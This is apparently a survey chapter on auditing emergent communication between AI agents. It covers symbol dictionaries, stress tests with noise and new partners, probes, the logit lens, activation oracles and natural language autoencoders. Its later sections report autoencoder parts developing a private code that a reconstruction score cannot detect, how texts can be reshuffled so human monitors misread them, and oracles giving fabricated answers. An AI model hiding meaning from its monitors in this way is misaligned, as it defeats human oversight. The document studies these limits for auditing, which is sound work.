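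Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per attribute and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way. The answerer used two symbols jointly to identify a pair of values, so the second had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol meant different things in different rounds. Each symbol kept a stable meaning only when the researchers erased the answerer's memory between rounds and cut its vocabulary to four symbols. Success on left-out objects then rose to 74.4%.

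Even in that code, a dictionary entry has to include the question. Answer 1 means "blue" after question X, which asks for the colour, and "triangle" after question Y, which asks for the shape. If the log includes the question, the PMI between 1 and "blue" is 2 after X. Without the question, and with the three questions equally common, it falls to 1, the same as the PMI between 1 and "triangle". The auditor would then conclude that the symbol was ambiguous, although it is never ambiguous in use.

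The form of the input can also lead agents to assign meanings to whole messages rather than to their parts. In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) taught agents single concepts before asking them to describe complete objects. Both success and the matching score reached 1.00 when the objects came as separate lists of attributes. When similar information came as pictures of QR codes, the agents succeeded 95% of the time, but the matching score was 0.17. The auditor should therefore score whole messages as well as their parts, and shouldn't take high success to mean that a word list will work.

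### Concepts missing from the list

All these methods start from a list of concepts that someone has chosen, so they can't find a concept that isn't on it. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, for example, the analyst supplies properties of the input, such as the first shape in the picture, including derived ones such as "both shapes are filled". The algorithm groups the messages by one property and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It records combinations of positions that vary together, and discards any position that has the same symbol in all groups.

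The researchers applied it to senders that described pictures of two shapes, one placed to the right of the other, above it or diagonally from it. With one way of processing the pictures, seven of the ten symbols in a message never changed. The rules for the other three positions were:

| Picture | Symbols in the three variable positions |
|---|---|
| Two empty circles | 12, any, any |
| Empty squares or crosses | 12, 10, any |
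| Two filled squares | any, any, 10 |
| Two filled circles | any, 10, 10 |
| One filled square and one filled circle | 10, 10, 10 |
| Any particular placement of the shapes | No rule found |

The fifth rule came from the derived property "both shapes are filled". The rules work better from picture to message than from message to picture, because the message 10,10,10 fits each of the last three shape patterns.

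The paper concludes that the messages don't encode how the shapes are placed. That may be true, since the receivers chose correctly only about 24% of the time. But the algorithm looks for symbols that stay constant, so it would miss a sender that used one symbol for "above" with squares and another with circles. Showing the receiver two candidates that differ only in placement would be a more direct test, but the paper checks its rules only against the log.

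With crops from real photographs, the receivers succeeded about 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule paired a long string with a single value, such as "skateboarding".

An auditor can sometimes tell that the list is incomplete by comparing how much information the messages contain with how much of it the listed concepts explain. A gap, like the one in the 2019 game with five-feature objects, means that the messages combine the listed concepts, depend on something else or contain random variation, but the comparison doesn't show which.

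### Speaking to the receiver

A dictionary can fit the log and still be wrong about what the receiver does. Suppose a sender always adds symbol 5 when the object is large, but the receiver has learned to rely on the other symbols. The entry "5 means large" would fit every message in the log, yet adding 5 to a message about a small object would not change the receiver's response. A program that scores thousands of possible pairings will also find some that fit the log by luck, and the auditor can expose the wrong ones by testing them on the receiver. These tests can include combinations that never occurred in the log, so that a success can't come from copying old messages.

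Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues ran this test in *Speaking Your Language* (2024), using a game about position. The receiver sees a long sequence of different numbers. The sender sees a stretch of five from that sequence, with the target hidden, and doesn't know where the stretch comes from, so it must describe the target by its neighbours, for example as the number just after 3. Each message has three symbols. All 16 trained pairs of agents succeeded more than 98% of the time.

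Lipinski and colleagues used normalised PMI to score whole messages, as well as single symbols and pairs of symbols in each position. They included relative positions among the candidate meanings because ordinary dataset labels would often omit them. Most agent pairs used whole messages as codes for targets at or next to the ends of the sequence. In one dictionary, 11,11,11 meant the first number and 18,18,18 meant the last. About a quarter of the agent pairs also combined symbols that had separate meanings. In the message 7,0,2, the symbols 0,2 meant the number 18, and 7 meant that the target was two places to its right.

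The researchers then generated inputs that each dictionary could describe, composed the messages and sent them to the trained receiver. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Entries in the message | Average success | Best pair of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message for a place at or next to an end | 90% | 94% |
| Whole message for a neighbouring number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| Part for a number, with 0 in place of the position part | 22% | 28% |
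| Part for a number and part for its position | 30% | 78% |

The 78% in the paper's abstract comes from the best pair. The average for composed messages was 30%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the recovered parts worked well for some pairs and hardly at all for others. The entries that worked reliably were the codes for the ends, which make up about 1% of messages. Lipinski and colleagues also chose the cut-off for accepting an entry to maximize translation accuracy, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

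The last two rows suggest that the position part matters, at least for the best pairs. But 0 is a poor blank, because it has its own use in messages such as 7,0,2. It would be better to replace the position part with another from the dictionary and check whether the receiver's choice moves to the predicted place. This test would also settle a discrepancy in the paper, whose sample dictionary gives the opposite direction for symbol 7. The auditor could send 7,0,2 and see whether the receiver chooses the number to the right or left of 18.

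When a composed message fails, the dictionary entry may be wrong, or the sender may never use that combination. Lipinski and colleagues compare the second case to English, where people pilot planes but not cars. A success confirms only how the receiver interprets an entry. An agent can send one code and understand another, so the auditor still needs the log to check how the sender uses it.

### Translating by belief

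Some agents send vectors of continuous numbers, which almost never repeat exactly and so can't be counted like symbols. Andreas and colleagues translated such messages into phrases that people had used in the same game, using their rule that a translation should leave the listener's beliefs unchanged. The method needs to know how likely the agent is to send each message in each situation, and how likely people are to use each phrase there. Bayes' rule then gives the beliefs:

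p(situation | message) ∝ p(message | situation) · p(situation).

Suppose two cars in a game must avoid colliding but can't see each other, and a car is equally likely to be at the crossing or away from it. The agent sends a certain vector 90% of the time at the crossing and 10% of the time elsewhere, so a listener who receives it should be 90% sure that the car is at the crossing. People say "ok" 60% of the time in both situations, and "crossing now" 18% of the time at the crossing and 2% elsewhere. "Ok" is the more common phrase when the agent sends the vector, but a listener who hears it should be only 50% sure that the car is at the crossing. "Crossing now" is the better translation because it should make the listener 90% sure, as the vector does.

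The researchers tested the method in their own driving game, in which a listener had to decide from a message which of two situations the speaker was in. Agents that received human messages translated by belief matching were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% when the translator chose the message that most often occurred in the same situations. With messages from another agent, they were right 85% of the time. When agents' messages were translated for a model of a human listener, the model was right 57% of the time with belief matching and 45% with the simpler method. This model had matched real people's judgements 77% of the time.

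The belief method did better than the competing methods, but it still lost much of the content. It also needs people to play the agents' game. For the driving task, the researchers collected nearly 400 games with more than 2,000 messages.

### Translating without parallel text

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, did not need human players. They trained agents to pick out one photograph from ten using six-symbol messages. The translation system received the messages and the photographs' captions as two separate bodies of text, and never saw which caption belonged with which message.

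The researchers took a language model trained on English and trained it further on agent messages. It learned to repair damaged sentences in both languages. It also learned by back-translation, translating a caption into agent symbols and then back into English. Comparing the result with the original caption measures the system's errors without a translated example.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing the nine wrong photographs. The table includes BLEU and CLIP scores. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human caption. CLIP, a separate model, measures how well a text fits an image.

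| Wrong photographs | Agents' success | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from a different category (inter-category) | 78% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Same category as the target, such as other giraffes | 71% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Random | 80% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Same broad group, such as other animals | 77% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The inter-category game produced the most translatable messages. Levy and colleagues suggest that this game pushed the agents towards naming categories, as captions do. Messages from the game with the same broad group were the most varied and the hardest to translate. An image's score in one training run was also independent of its score in other runs of the same game, which suggests that each run had produced its own code.

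For comparison, the same approach scored 5.65 BLEU when translating Chinese captions, although it had fewer of them to learn from. Real captions had a CLIP score of about 0.29, so the best translations closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the untrained agents' score and theirs. These translations generally captured the main theme of a photograph but sometimes ended with something that wasn't in it, such as "and a mouse". The researchers suspect that the system had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length.

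That kind of error is hard to notice, because a system trained on captions can write a plausible caption whatever the message contains. The untrained agents serve as a control, and their very low BLEU score shows that the method can't turn arbitrary symbols into matching captions. But their messages were also far less predictable than those of trained agents, with an entropy of 14.3 compared with 6.8 to 9.3, so the score may be low only because the system failed to learn how to produce sensible English from them.

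Mismatched messages make a stricter control. The auditor gives the trained translator a message that the same sender produced for a different photograph, then compares the English output with captions of the original photograph. The translator's command of English is unchanged, so its score on mismatched messages shows how well it can do by producing typical captions. Only the difference between the matched and mismatched scores is evidence about the messages.

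As a further check, Levy and colleagues propose that future work translate the English back into agent symbols and test how well the receiver does with them. An auditor could use this check on single phrases, for example by removing "and a mouse" from the English before translating it back. If the removal doesn't change the receiver's choices, even when only some of the photographs show a mouse, the auditor has no reason to keep "mouse" in the translation.

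## Testing the dictionary on new inputs and new partners

A dictionary can predict the messages for one collection of photographs and still be wrong about what the symbols mean, because properties that occur together in the log may occur separately elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to give the agents inputs unlike those in the log. Pairing the agents with new partners also shows whether an entry holds for other agents or only for one pair.

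### The photograph game without photographs

The best-known case is the 2017 photograph game, whose designers concluded that its symbols stood for general conceptual properties. Baroni, who had helped to write that conclusion, tested it with Bouchacourt in *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018). They rebuilt both versions of the game, one showing both agents the same photographs and the other showing them different photographs of the same concepts, using the "informed" sender, 463 concepts and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. They trained each version from 100 random seeds (starting points) and counted a run as successful if the pair won at least 80% of its validation games. Ninety-six runs succeeded with the same photographs, but only 19 did with different ones.

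They first looked at how the agents represented the photographs. Each agent turned the vision network's list of 4,096 numbers for a photograph into a shorter list of its own. Nobody can compare these lists entry by entry, because the tenth number in the sender's list has no connection with the tenth in the receiver's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, instead measures how similar the photographs are to one another within each system, then compares those similarities across systems. As *Representational geometry* explains, this removes the need to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which in another.

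Three items are enough to show the method. For each system, we calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of items, which is 1 if their lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Then we rank the pairs from most to least similar. Here are some invented values:

| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.8 (1st) | 0.3 (2nd) | 0.2 (2nd) |
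| Wolf and car | 0.2 (2nd) | 0.9 (1st) | 0.7 (1st) |
| Dog and car | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.1 (3rd) | −0.4 (3rd) |

The RSA score is the correlation between two rankings,

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The sender and receiver rank the pairs identically, so their score is 1. The sender and the input disagree by one place on two pairs, so their score is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. These agents agree with each other that a wolf is more like a car than like a dog.

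Bouchacourt and Baroni made the same calculation for 4,610 new photographs, which form about 10.6 million pairs:

| Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, 96 successful | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, 4 failed | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, 19 successful | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, 81 failed | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

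The similarities between photographs were almost identical inside the two successful agents, but differed greatly from those in the vision network. Photographs of the same concept became less alike inside the sender. In the input, their similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above the average pair, but in the sender it was only 0.57 above when both agents saw the same photographs and 1.07 when they saw different ones. This is evidence against the harmless explanation that the agents had stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game never required it. That would have made photographs of the same concept more alike. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

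RSA scores can be misleading. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that networks computing the same kind of function can look less similar to each other than to a network computing something simpler, because a few features can dominate the similarities. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that RSA reliably reflects what networks compute only when the constraints on the networks allow a single similarity structure. A score of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that the agents had lost the concepts, because the concepts might survive in features that contribute little to the score.

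The noise test gives more direct evidence because it measures what the agents can do. Bouchacourt and Baroni took the best pair from each version and replaced the photographs with lists of random numbers. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

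A code can work on noise if it compares the two inputs. Suppose symbol 7 means "the target has the higher 17th number". The receiver can use it to choose between a dog and a car, or between two lists of random numbers.

To test whether the symbols compared the two inputs in a pair, the researchers drew 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and presented each pair twice, switching the target the second time. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. They concluded that the symbols marked a relation within the pair rather than stable kinds of object. This result alone doesn't prove that, because a sender that gave each input a fixed name, using 100 names equally often, would also change symbol in about 99% of pairs.

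Stronger evidence comes from the 2017 results, in which the "agnostic" senders won 99% of their games with only two symbols. If the symbol had depended only on the target, the target and distractor would have had the same symbol in about half the games or more. The receiver would have had to guess in those games, so the pair could have won at most about 75% overall. The senders must therefore have taken the distractor into account. An auditor can test this directly by keeping the target, changing the distractor and seeing whether the symbol changes.

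The noise result undermines the claim that the symbols named concepts. Lazaridou and colleagues measured a real link between symbols and categories, but agents can produce such a link by comparing visual features, because members of a category tend to share features. By 2020, Lazaridou and Baroni were describing the symbols as ad-hoc signals, probably based on comparisons of shallow visual properties.

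We don't know which properties these were. When the two agents saw different photographs, their inputs had little in common except the concepts, yet the pairs still won 72% and 83% of games, so their messages must have carried some information correlated with the concept. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore overstate their result when they suggest that the agents extracted no information about concepts. The noise test shows that the agents could communicate without concepts, but it doesn't show that concepts made no difference when the agents saw photographs.

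### Changing the training images

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni tried to prevent such codes by randomly cropping, recolouring or blurring each image, so that the sender and receiver saw different versions of the same picture. This made exact pixel values much less useful for communication. It also avoided the labelling needed to show the agents different photographs of one concept.

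The agents learned to see from scratch, using 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The sender had 2,048 symbols and sent one per game, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The researchers then tested the trained agents on unaltered photographs and on 49,152 images of random pixels:

| Training images | Vision networks | New photographs, familiar categories | New categories | Noise |
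|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Unaltered | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The agents that scored highest on photographs were also the ones that could communicate about noise. An auditor who chose a code by its success rate, even on new categories, would have chosen the wrong one. The vision networks from unaltered training also held little information about categories. A simple classifier using their output identified fewer than 5% of photographs correctly, compared with about 60% after altered training.

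Dessì and colleagues warn that a score at chance on noise does not prove that the symbols have meanings people would recognise. Symbols that encoded background or lighting could still work on altered images and score at chance on noise. They therefore compared the symbols with the photographs' labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between categories that shared a symbol was 0.18 with altered images and separate networks, and 0.08 with unaltered images. Some of the common symbols seemed to cover birds on branches, dogs indoors, or objects that glow in the dark. A dictionary that used only the 1,000 category names would have missed these groups, even though people can understand them.

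Such readings should also be tested on other collections of pictures. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) trained agents that exchanged lists of 16 or 64 numbers. These agents also scored at chance on noise. The researchers separated the messages into features and found one whose closest photographs all showed black dogs on white backgrounds. In a collection of scenes, the pictures closest to that feature mostly showed other dark things on white, including people in black clothing and killer whales. The feature had seemed to mean "black dog" only because the dark shapes on white in the first collection happened to be dogs.

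### Similar distractors and more complicated inputs

A correct entry may also be less specific than it looks, because a receiver can usually tell the target from random distractors without a detailed message. Mahaut and colleagues tested this by taking all the distractors from the target's own category. Success fell from 95–99% to 31–49%, even with half as many candidates. Guessing would have succeeded about 3% of the time, so the messages contained some detail beyond the category, but much less than the original score suggested.

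Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) tested two kinds of change in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*. Some tests used similar distractors, and others showed two objects per picture to agents that had trained with one. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the receiver chose among 100 candidates. VQEL, the third method in the table, first trains the sender to understand its own messages.

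| Change | Gumbel-softmax | REINFORCE | VQEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One handwritten digit → two | 80% → 24% | 87% → 26% | 90% → 42% |
| One coloured shape → two | 84% → 39% | 87% → 46% | 89% → 48% |
| Random photographs → same category | 74% → 35% | 86% → 31% | 90% → 43% |
| Random scenes → similar scenes | 86% → 41% | 89% → 43% | 89% → 50% |

These drops have different implications for a dictionary. In the last two rows, the sender's message depended only on the target, so a photograph got the same message whatever the distractors were. The entries could still be correct even though the messages no longer singled out one candidate. In the first two rows, the sender's own input changed. The sender might have described one of the two objects or produced a message that fitted neither, so the auditor has to check the entries again.

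The success rate also depends on the number of candidates. In *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026), the same listener with the same messages found the target 98.8% of the time among 32 pictures and 49.8% among 5,000. An auditor can therefore infer little from a success rate about how specific the messages are without knowing how many distractors there were and how the researchers chose them.

As a remedy, Samiei and colleagues have the sender check each message before sending it, using its own message-reading network to see whether the message distinguishes the target from the other candidates. The sender then adjusts the weights that generate messages, and it can use up to 15 symbols. With two digits, accuracy rose by up to 35% over the other methods. But the sender adjusts a fresh copy of its weights for each set of candidates, so a symbol's meaning could change between sets. An auditor's dictionary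 built from the original sender might not fit the adjusted messages.

### Strangers

A code can also fail because the partner is new. In Cope's experiments, one agent is the teacher and the other is the student. Both see three items in turn, and the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher then sees one of the items again, out of the student's sight, and sends a symbol so the student can name the item. Six agents trained separately, each by playing with itself, and all scored perfectly. When they played one another, they averaged 39%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They had ignored the lesson at the start of each game and relied on codes already stored in their weights.

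Reshuffling the symbols before every training game raised success with strangers to 96%. A second method replaced some of the teacher's symbols at random during the lesson, and the teacher had to use the replacements afterwards. Success reached 98% when symbols were replaced 30% of the time. It fell to 49% when every symbol was replaced, because the teachers never learned to give each item its own symbol. For agents trained in these ways, a dictionary entry has to describe a rule, such as "this symbol stands for whatever it accompanied in the lesson".

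A sender can fail with a receiver from another pair even if its dictionary is correct, because the two pairs may use different symbols for the same meanings. An auditor with a dictionary for each pair can check this by translating the first sender's symbols into the second pair's code before passing them to the second receiver. If the receiver then succeeds, both dictionaries have captured the information it needs.

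Strangers may also have different senses. Pitzer and Mihai (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, trained a sender that heard sounds with a receiver that saw pictures, then paired it with a receiver that had learned from another sender and heard sounds itself. Further training together helped the new pair, but the sender became less successful with its old partner:

| Rounds of further training | New partner | Old partner |
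|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% (guessing) | 82.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| 15 | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| 100 | 84.2% | 71.2% |

After 15 rounds, success with the new partner rose sharply once the two had exchanged a first message. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the sender may have used the reply to recognise its partner and adjust its code. If so, the sender could use different messages for the same sound with different partners, and the log would have to record who received each message.

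Agents that see differently can still develop a common code if they train together. Mahaut and colleagues did this with seven vision networks that differed in design or training. Across all pairings, communication succeeded about 97% of the time on average, and the similarity between two networks, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), did not predict how well they communicated. A newcomer could learn the existing code faster than the whole group could develop a new one.

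Without a shared reward, differences in vision matter more. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, had one agent propose a sequence of five symbols for a picture. The other was more likely to adopt it if it fitted its own view of the picture at least as well as its own sequence did. They then tested whether each agent could match pictures with its partner's sequences, choosing from ten candidates:

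| Vision networks | RSA score between them | Finding the sequence for a picture | Finding the picture for a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 92.3% | 75.5% |
| Larger and smaller versions of one model | 0.42 | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| Two different models | 0.07 | 59.0% | 35.5% |

When the agents were two different models, the shared sequences were fewer and covered broader groups of pictures. They also suited one agent better. The success rate for finding the sequence for a picture was 70.3% in one direction and 47.7% in the other, so an auditor should test each direction separately.

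A control run shows why agreement between agents is not enough. When the listener accepted every proposal, the two agents' sequences still had an RSA score of 0.77 with each other, largely because the agents used only 3.5 different sequences on average, compared with 90.8 under the normal rule. They found the right picture 15.8% of the time.

Drawings are easier for strangers to understand than arbitrary symbols. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), senders drew lines and receivers chose among ten pictures. Agents trained alone understood strangers' drawings of handwritten digits 22.9% of the time, compared with 89.8% for agents from groups of 256. With photographs of objects, success rose from 15.7% to 46.0% in groups of 64. Drawings from larger groups resembled their targets more closely, but people would still find them highly abstract, so success with strangers doesn't guarantee that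 a person could read the code.

The unfamiliar partners in Kim's test had the same design and differed only in their training group and random start. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) questions whether partners that differ only in their random seed are a hard enough test. An auditor should include partners with other designs and vision networks if the sender is likely to be used with them.

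### A checklist of stress tests

Before each test, the auditor should write down what the dictionary predicts, so that a poor entry can't escape through a new interpretation afterwards.

| Test | What to do | False reading it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Give both agents the same random inputs and measure their success | "The agents need symbols for kinds of object", when they can communicate without any objects |
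| New distractor, same target | If the sender sees the distractors, change them and check whether its symbol changes | "A means living thing", when A marks a difference between two pictures |
| New examples of the same concept | Use pictures from another source, with other backgrounds, and show each agent a different one | "Black dog", when the message tracks any dark shape on white |
| Near-identical distractors | Add candidates that differ from the target in one detail that the entry mentions | "Brown terrier", when the message fits any dog |
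| More complicated inputs | Add a second object and predict the new message | "A means red square" as a general rule, when it holds only for pictures with one object |
| New partner | Pair the sender with receivers from other training runs, including some with different vision | "A means car" for all such agents, when it does so only for one pair |

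## Reading meanings from inside the network

A stress test can show that "black dog" is the wrong entry for a signal, but not what the sender responds to instead. An auditor with access to the weights can look for this in the network's activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict one chosen fact from an activation. Newer tools turn activations into words, so the auditor doesn't have to choose the fact in advance.

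### Linear probes

In the 2017 photograph game, some senders used two symbols that seemed to mean "living" and "non-living". Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the activations of such a sender distinguish living things from everything else. The auditor can train a probe as follows:

1. Collect a few thousand photographs of many kinds of thing, and label each one "living" or "non-living".
2. Run the sender on each photograph and record its activation h at one layer.
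3. Put some photographs aside. On the rest, adjust a list of weights w and a constant b until p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) is close to 1 for living things and close to 0 for the others. Here w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up.
4. Apply the finished formula to the photographs put aside and count how often it is right.

With the weights (2, −1) and a constant of 0, the probe gives p = 0.92 for the activation (1.5, 0.5), so it predicts a living thing. It gives p = 0.27 for the activation (0.2, 1.4), so it predicts a non-living one. A linear probe only multiplies and adds before the last step, which limits how much it can compute on its own.

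A probe can memorise its training labels. An activation in a language model often has thousands of numbers, so a probe can have more weights than training examples, which lets it fit almost any set of labels. Testing on new photographs catches only some of this memorisation. If the new photographs show the same forty kinds of thing as the training photographs, the probe may have learned a separate answer for each kind and nothing about living things in general.

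The control is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. The auditor flips a coin for each kind of thing, so all dogs might be labeled "heads" and all horses "tails", and repeats steps 3 and 4. If the probe scores 95% on "living" and 93% on the coin-flip labels, it can learn almost any grouping of the forty kinds, and the 95% is poor evidence that the sender represents "living". If it scores only 60% on the coin-flip labels, the real category is much easier to find in the activations than an arbitrary one.

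Even an accurate probe shows only that the sender's activation contains a fact. Suppose the activation has one number for "living" and another for brightness, and the layer that chooses the symbol gives the first number a weight of zero. The probe would read "living" perfectly, although the symbol depends only on brightness.

To find out whether the network uses a fact, the auditor has to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes, much as replacing a message tests whether the receiver responds to it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take as their standard an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed an internal feature for Texas and put in one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

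### The logit lens

The tools that produce words work on language models because they use the model's own vocabulary. A language model scores each possible next token (a word or part of one) by rescaling the activation from its last layer and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with the activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

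For example, suppose a model has to give the chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26. If the rescaled activation in a middle layer is (1, 2), and the rows for "iron" and "Fe" are (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.1), then "iron" scores 2.5 and "Fe" scores 1.2. The lens ranks "iron" first, although the model's answer is "Fe".

The logit lens needs no training, but it gives only single tokens and assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same way as the last one. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a model that must infer "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". A newer lens that corrects for the layers in between still finds only the fragment "black", ranked eighth. Their method has the model complete such fragments into candidate concepts, then compares each candidate's activation with the original one.

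Across 2,400 prompts and five models, this method put the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% or 54.5% of prompts, depending on the underlying lens. A method that uses a fixed list of concepts did so for 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the rate was between 80.2% and 98.8%, so the main difficulty is finding the candidates. Swapping one concept's vector for another moved the models' answers in the expected direction, which is evidence that the models use the information the method reads.

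### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study that answers questions about an activation. Denamganaï describes how it works. The prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, the program takes the oracle's own vector r at the placeholder and adds the activation h, rescaled to the same length:

r + ‖r‖ · h/‖h‖.

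The oracle learns from questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained or which words came just before the activation. For other questions, the auditor has to hope that this skill carries over.

The question can also suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also produced confident but fabricated answers. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible yes from the question alone.

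### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method that needs neither questions nor labels. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser takes in an activation where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs of English. The activation reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

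‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²,

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly.

This is a reconstruction game in which the verbaliser is the sender, the reconstructor is the receiver and the activation is the target. The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation. The verbaliser outputs discrete words, so it is trained by reinforcement learning, with the reconstruction error as a penalty.

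This reward doesn't require the words to have their usual meanings, so the researchers begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises the text that led up to each activation, and both parts train on these summaries before they play the game. The warm start alone explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and the game raises the figure to between 60% and 80%. A second penalty discourages drift from the verbaliser's initial style. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score went up, because the two parts were developing a private code.

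### What a reconstruction score can't certify

Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can rule such a code out. Let σ be any one-to-one reshuffling of the texts a verbaliser could write. The new verbaliser writes σ(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and the new reconstructor undoes the reshuffling before it reads. The round trip is then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where ∘ means that the step on the right comes first. The two reshufflings cancel, so any score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. This is the relabelling argument again, with whole texts in place of signals.

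A person who reads the text has no σ⁻¹. Denamganaï writes J_M(AV) for how well a monitor M, meaning anyone or anything that reads the explanations, can tell true accounts of the activation from false ones. The second result is

J_M(σ ∘ AV) = J_(M∘σ)(AV).

Taking the reshuffled texts at face value is exactly as bad as misreading the original texts through σ. If σ swaps "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere, a reader will be wrong about every conversation on either subject, but the reconstruction score will not change. So even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a human reader will understand the texts correctly.

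The warm start pushes trained verbalisers towards English, so the theorem doesn't show that they use strange codes. But an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï reports, suggests that the score does little to keep the explanations sensible. They gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible explanations. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard one, but a language-model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard one's. The standard one's figure had itself fallen from 21% during training.

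Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion through a philosophical argument. They say that a sentence can identify an activation without describing what the activation does, and that the reconstructor only needs the sentence to identify it. In the same way, the word "dolphin" in the 2017 photograph game identified a stretch of sea without describing it.

Reconstruction is also a weak check on single claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge any one claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests claims one at a time. As Denamganaï describes this audit, it reverses a claim and counts it as grounded if the reconstruction score falls by at least 0.05. Only about 2% of the prominent claims passed.

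### One true account among close rivals

Denamganaï then measured directly what a reader can learn, using the published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The activations came from a point near the end of 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed, for example turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. The changed words could not appear in the conversation, and a judge that read the conversation had to prefer the true account in either order.

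Each monitor ranked the accounts using only its own evidence: the explanation, the activation or the transcript. Its score was the share of rivals that it ranked below the true account, counting ties as half. A monitor could score above 50% without any evidence, because edited sentences sometimes sound edited. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with evidence from a different conversation, which gave its shuffled-evidence floor, and reported the gain:

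gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A language-model judge that read Qwen's explanations scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. This gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the 0.437 between the floor and a perfect score.

In an easier version, called identification, the wrong accounts were true accounts of other conversations. The results for Qwen were:

| Monitor and its evidence | Identifying the conversation | Close rivals | Close rivals, true account reworded |
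|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Language-model judge, explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, explanation | 58% | 18% | 2%* |
| Gemma's reconstructor, explanation | 64% | 18% | 7%* |
| Reconstructor, activation | 60% | 18% | 2%* |
| Linear probe, activation | 74% | 17% | 5%* |
| Small entailment model, explanation | 3%* | 7%* | 3%* |

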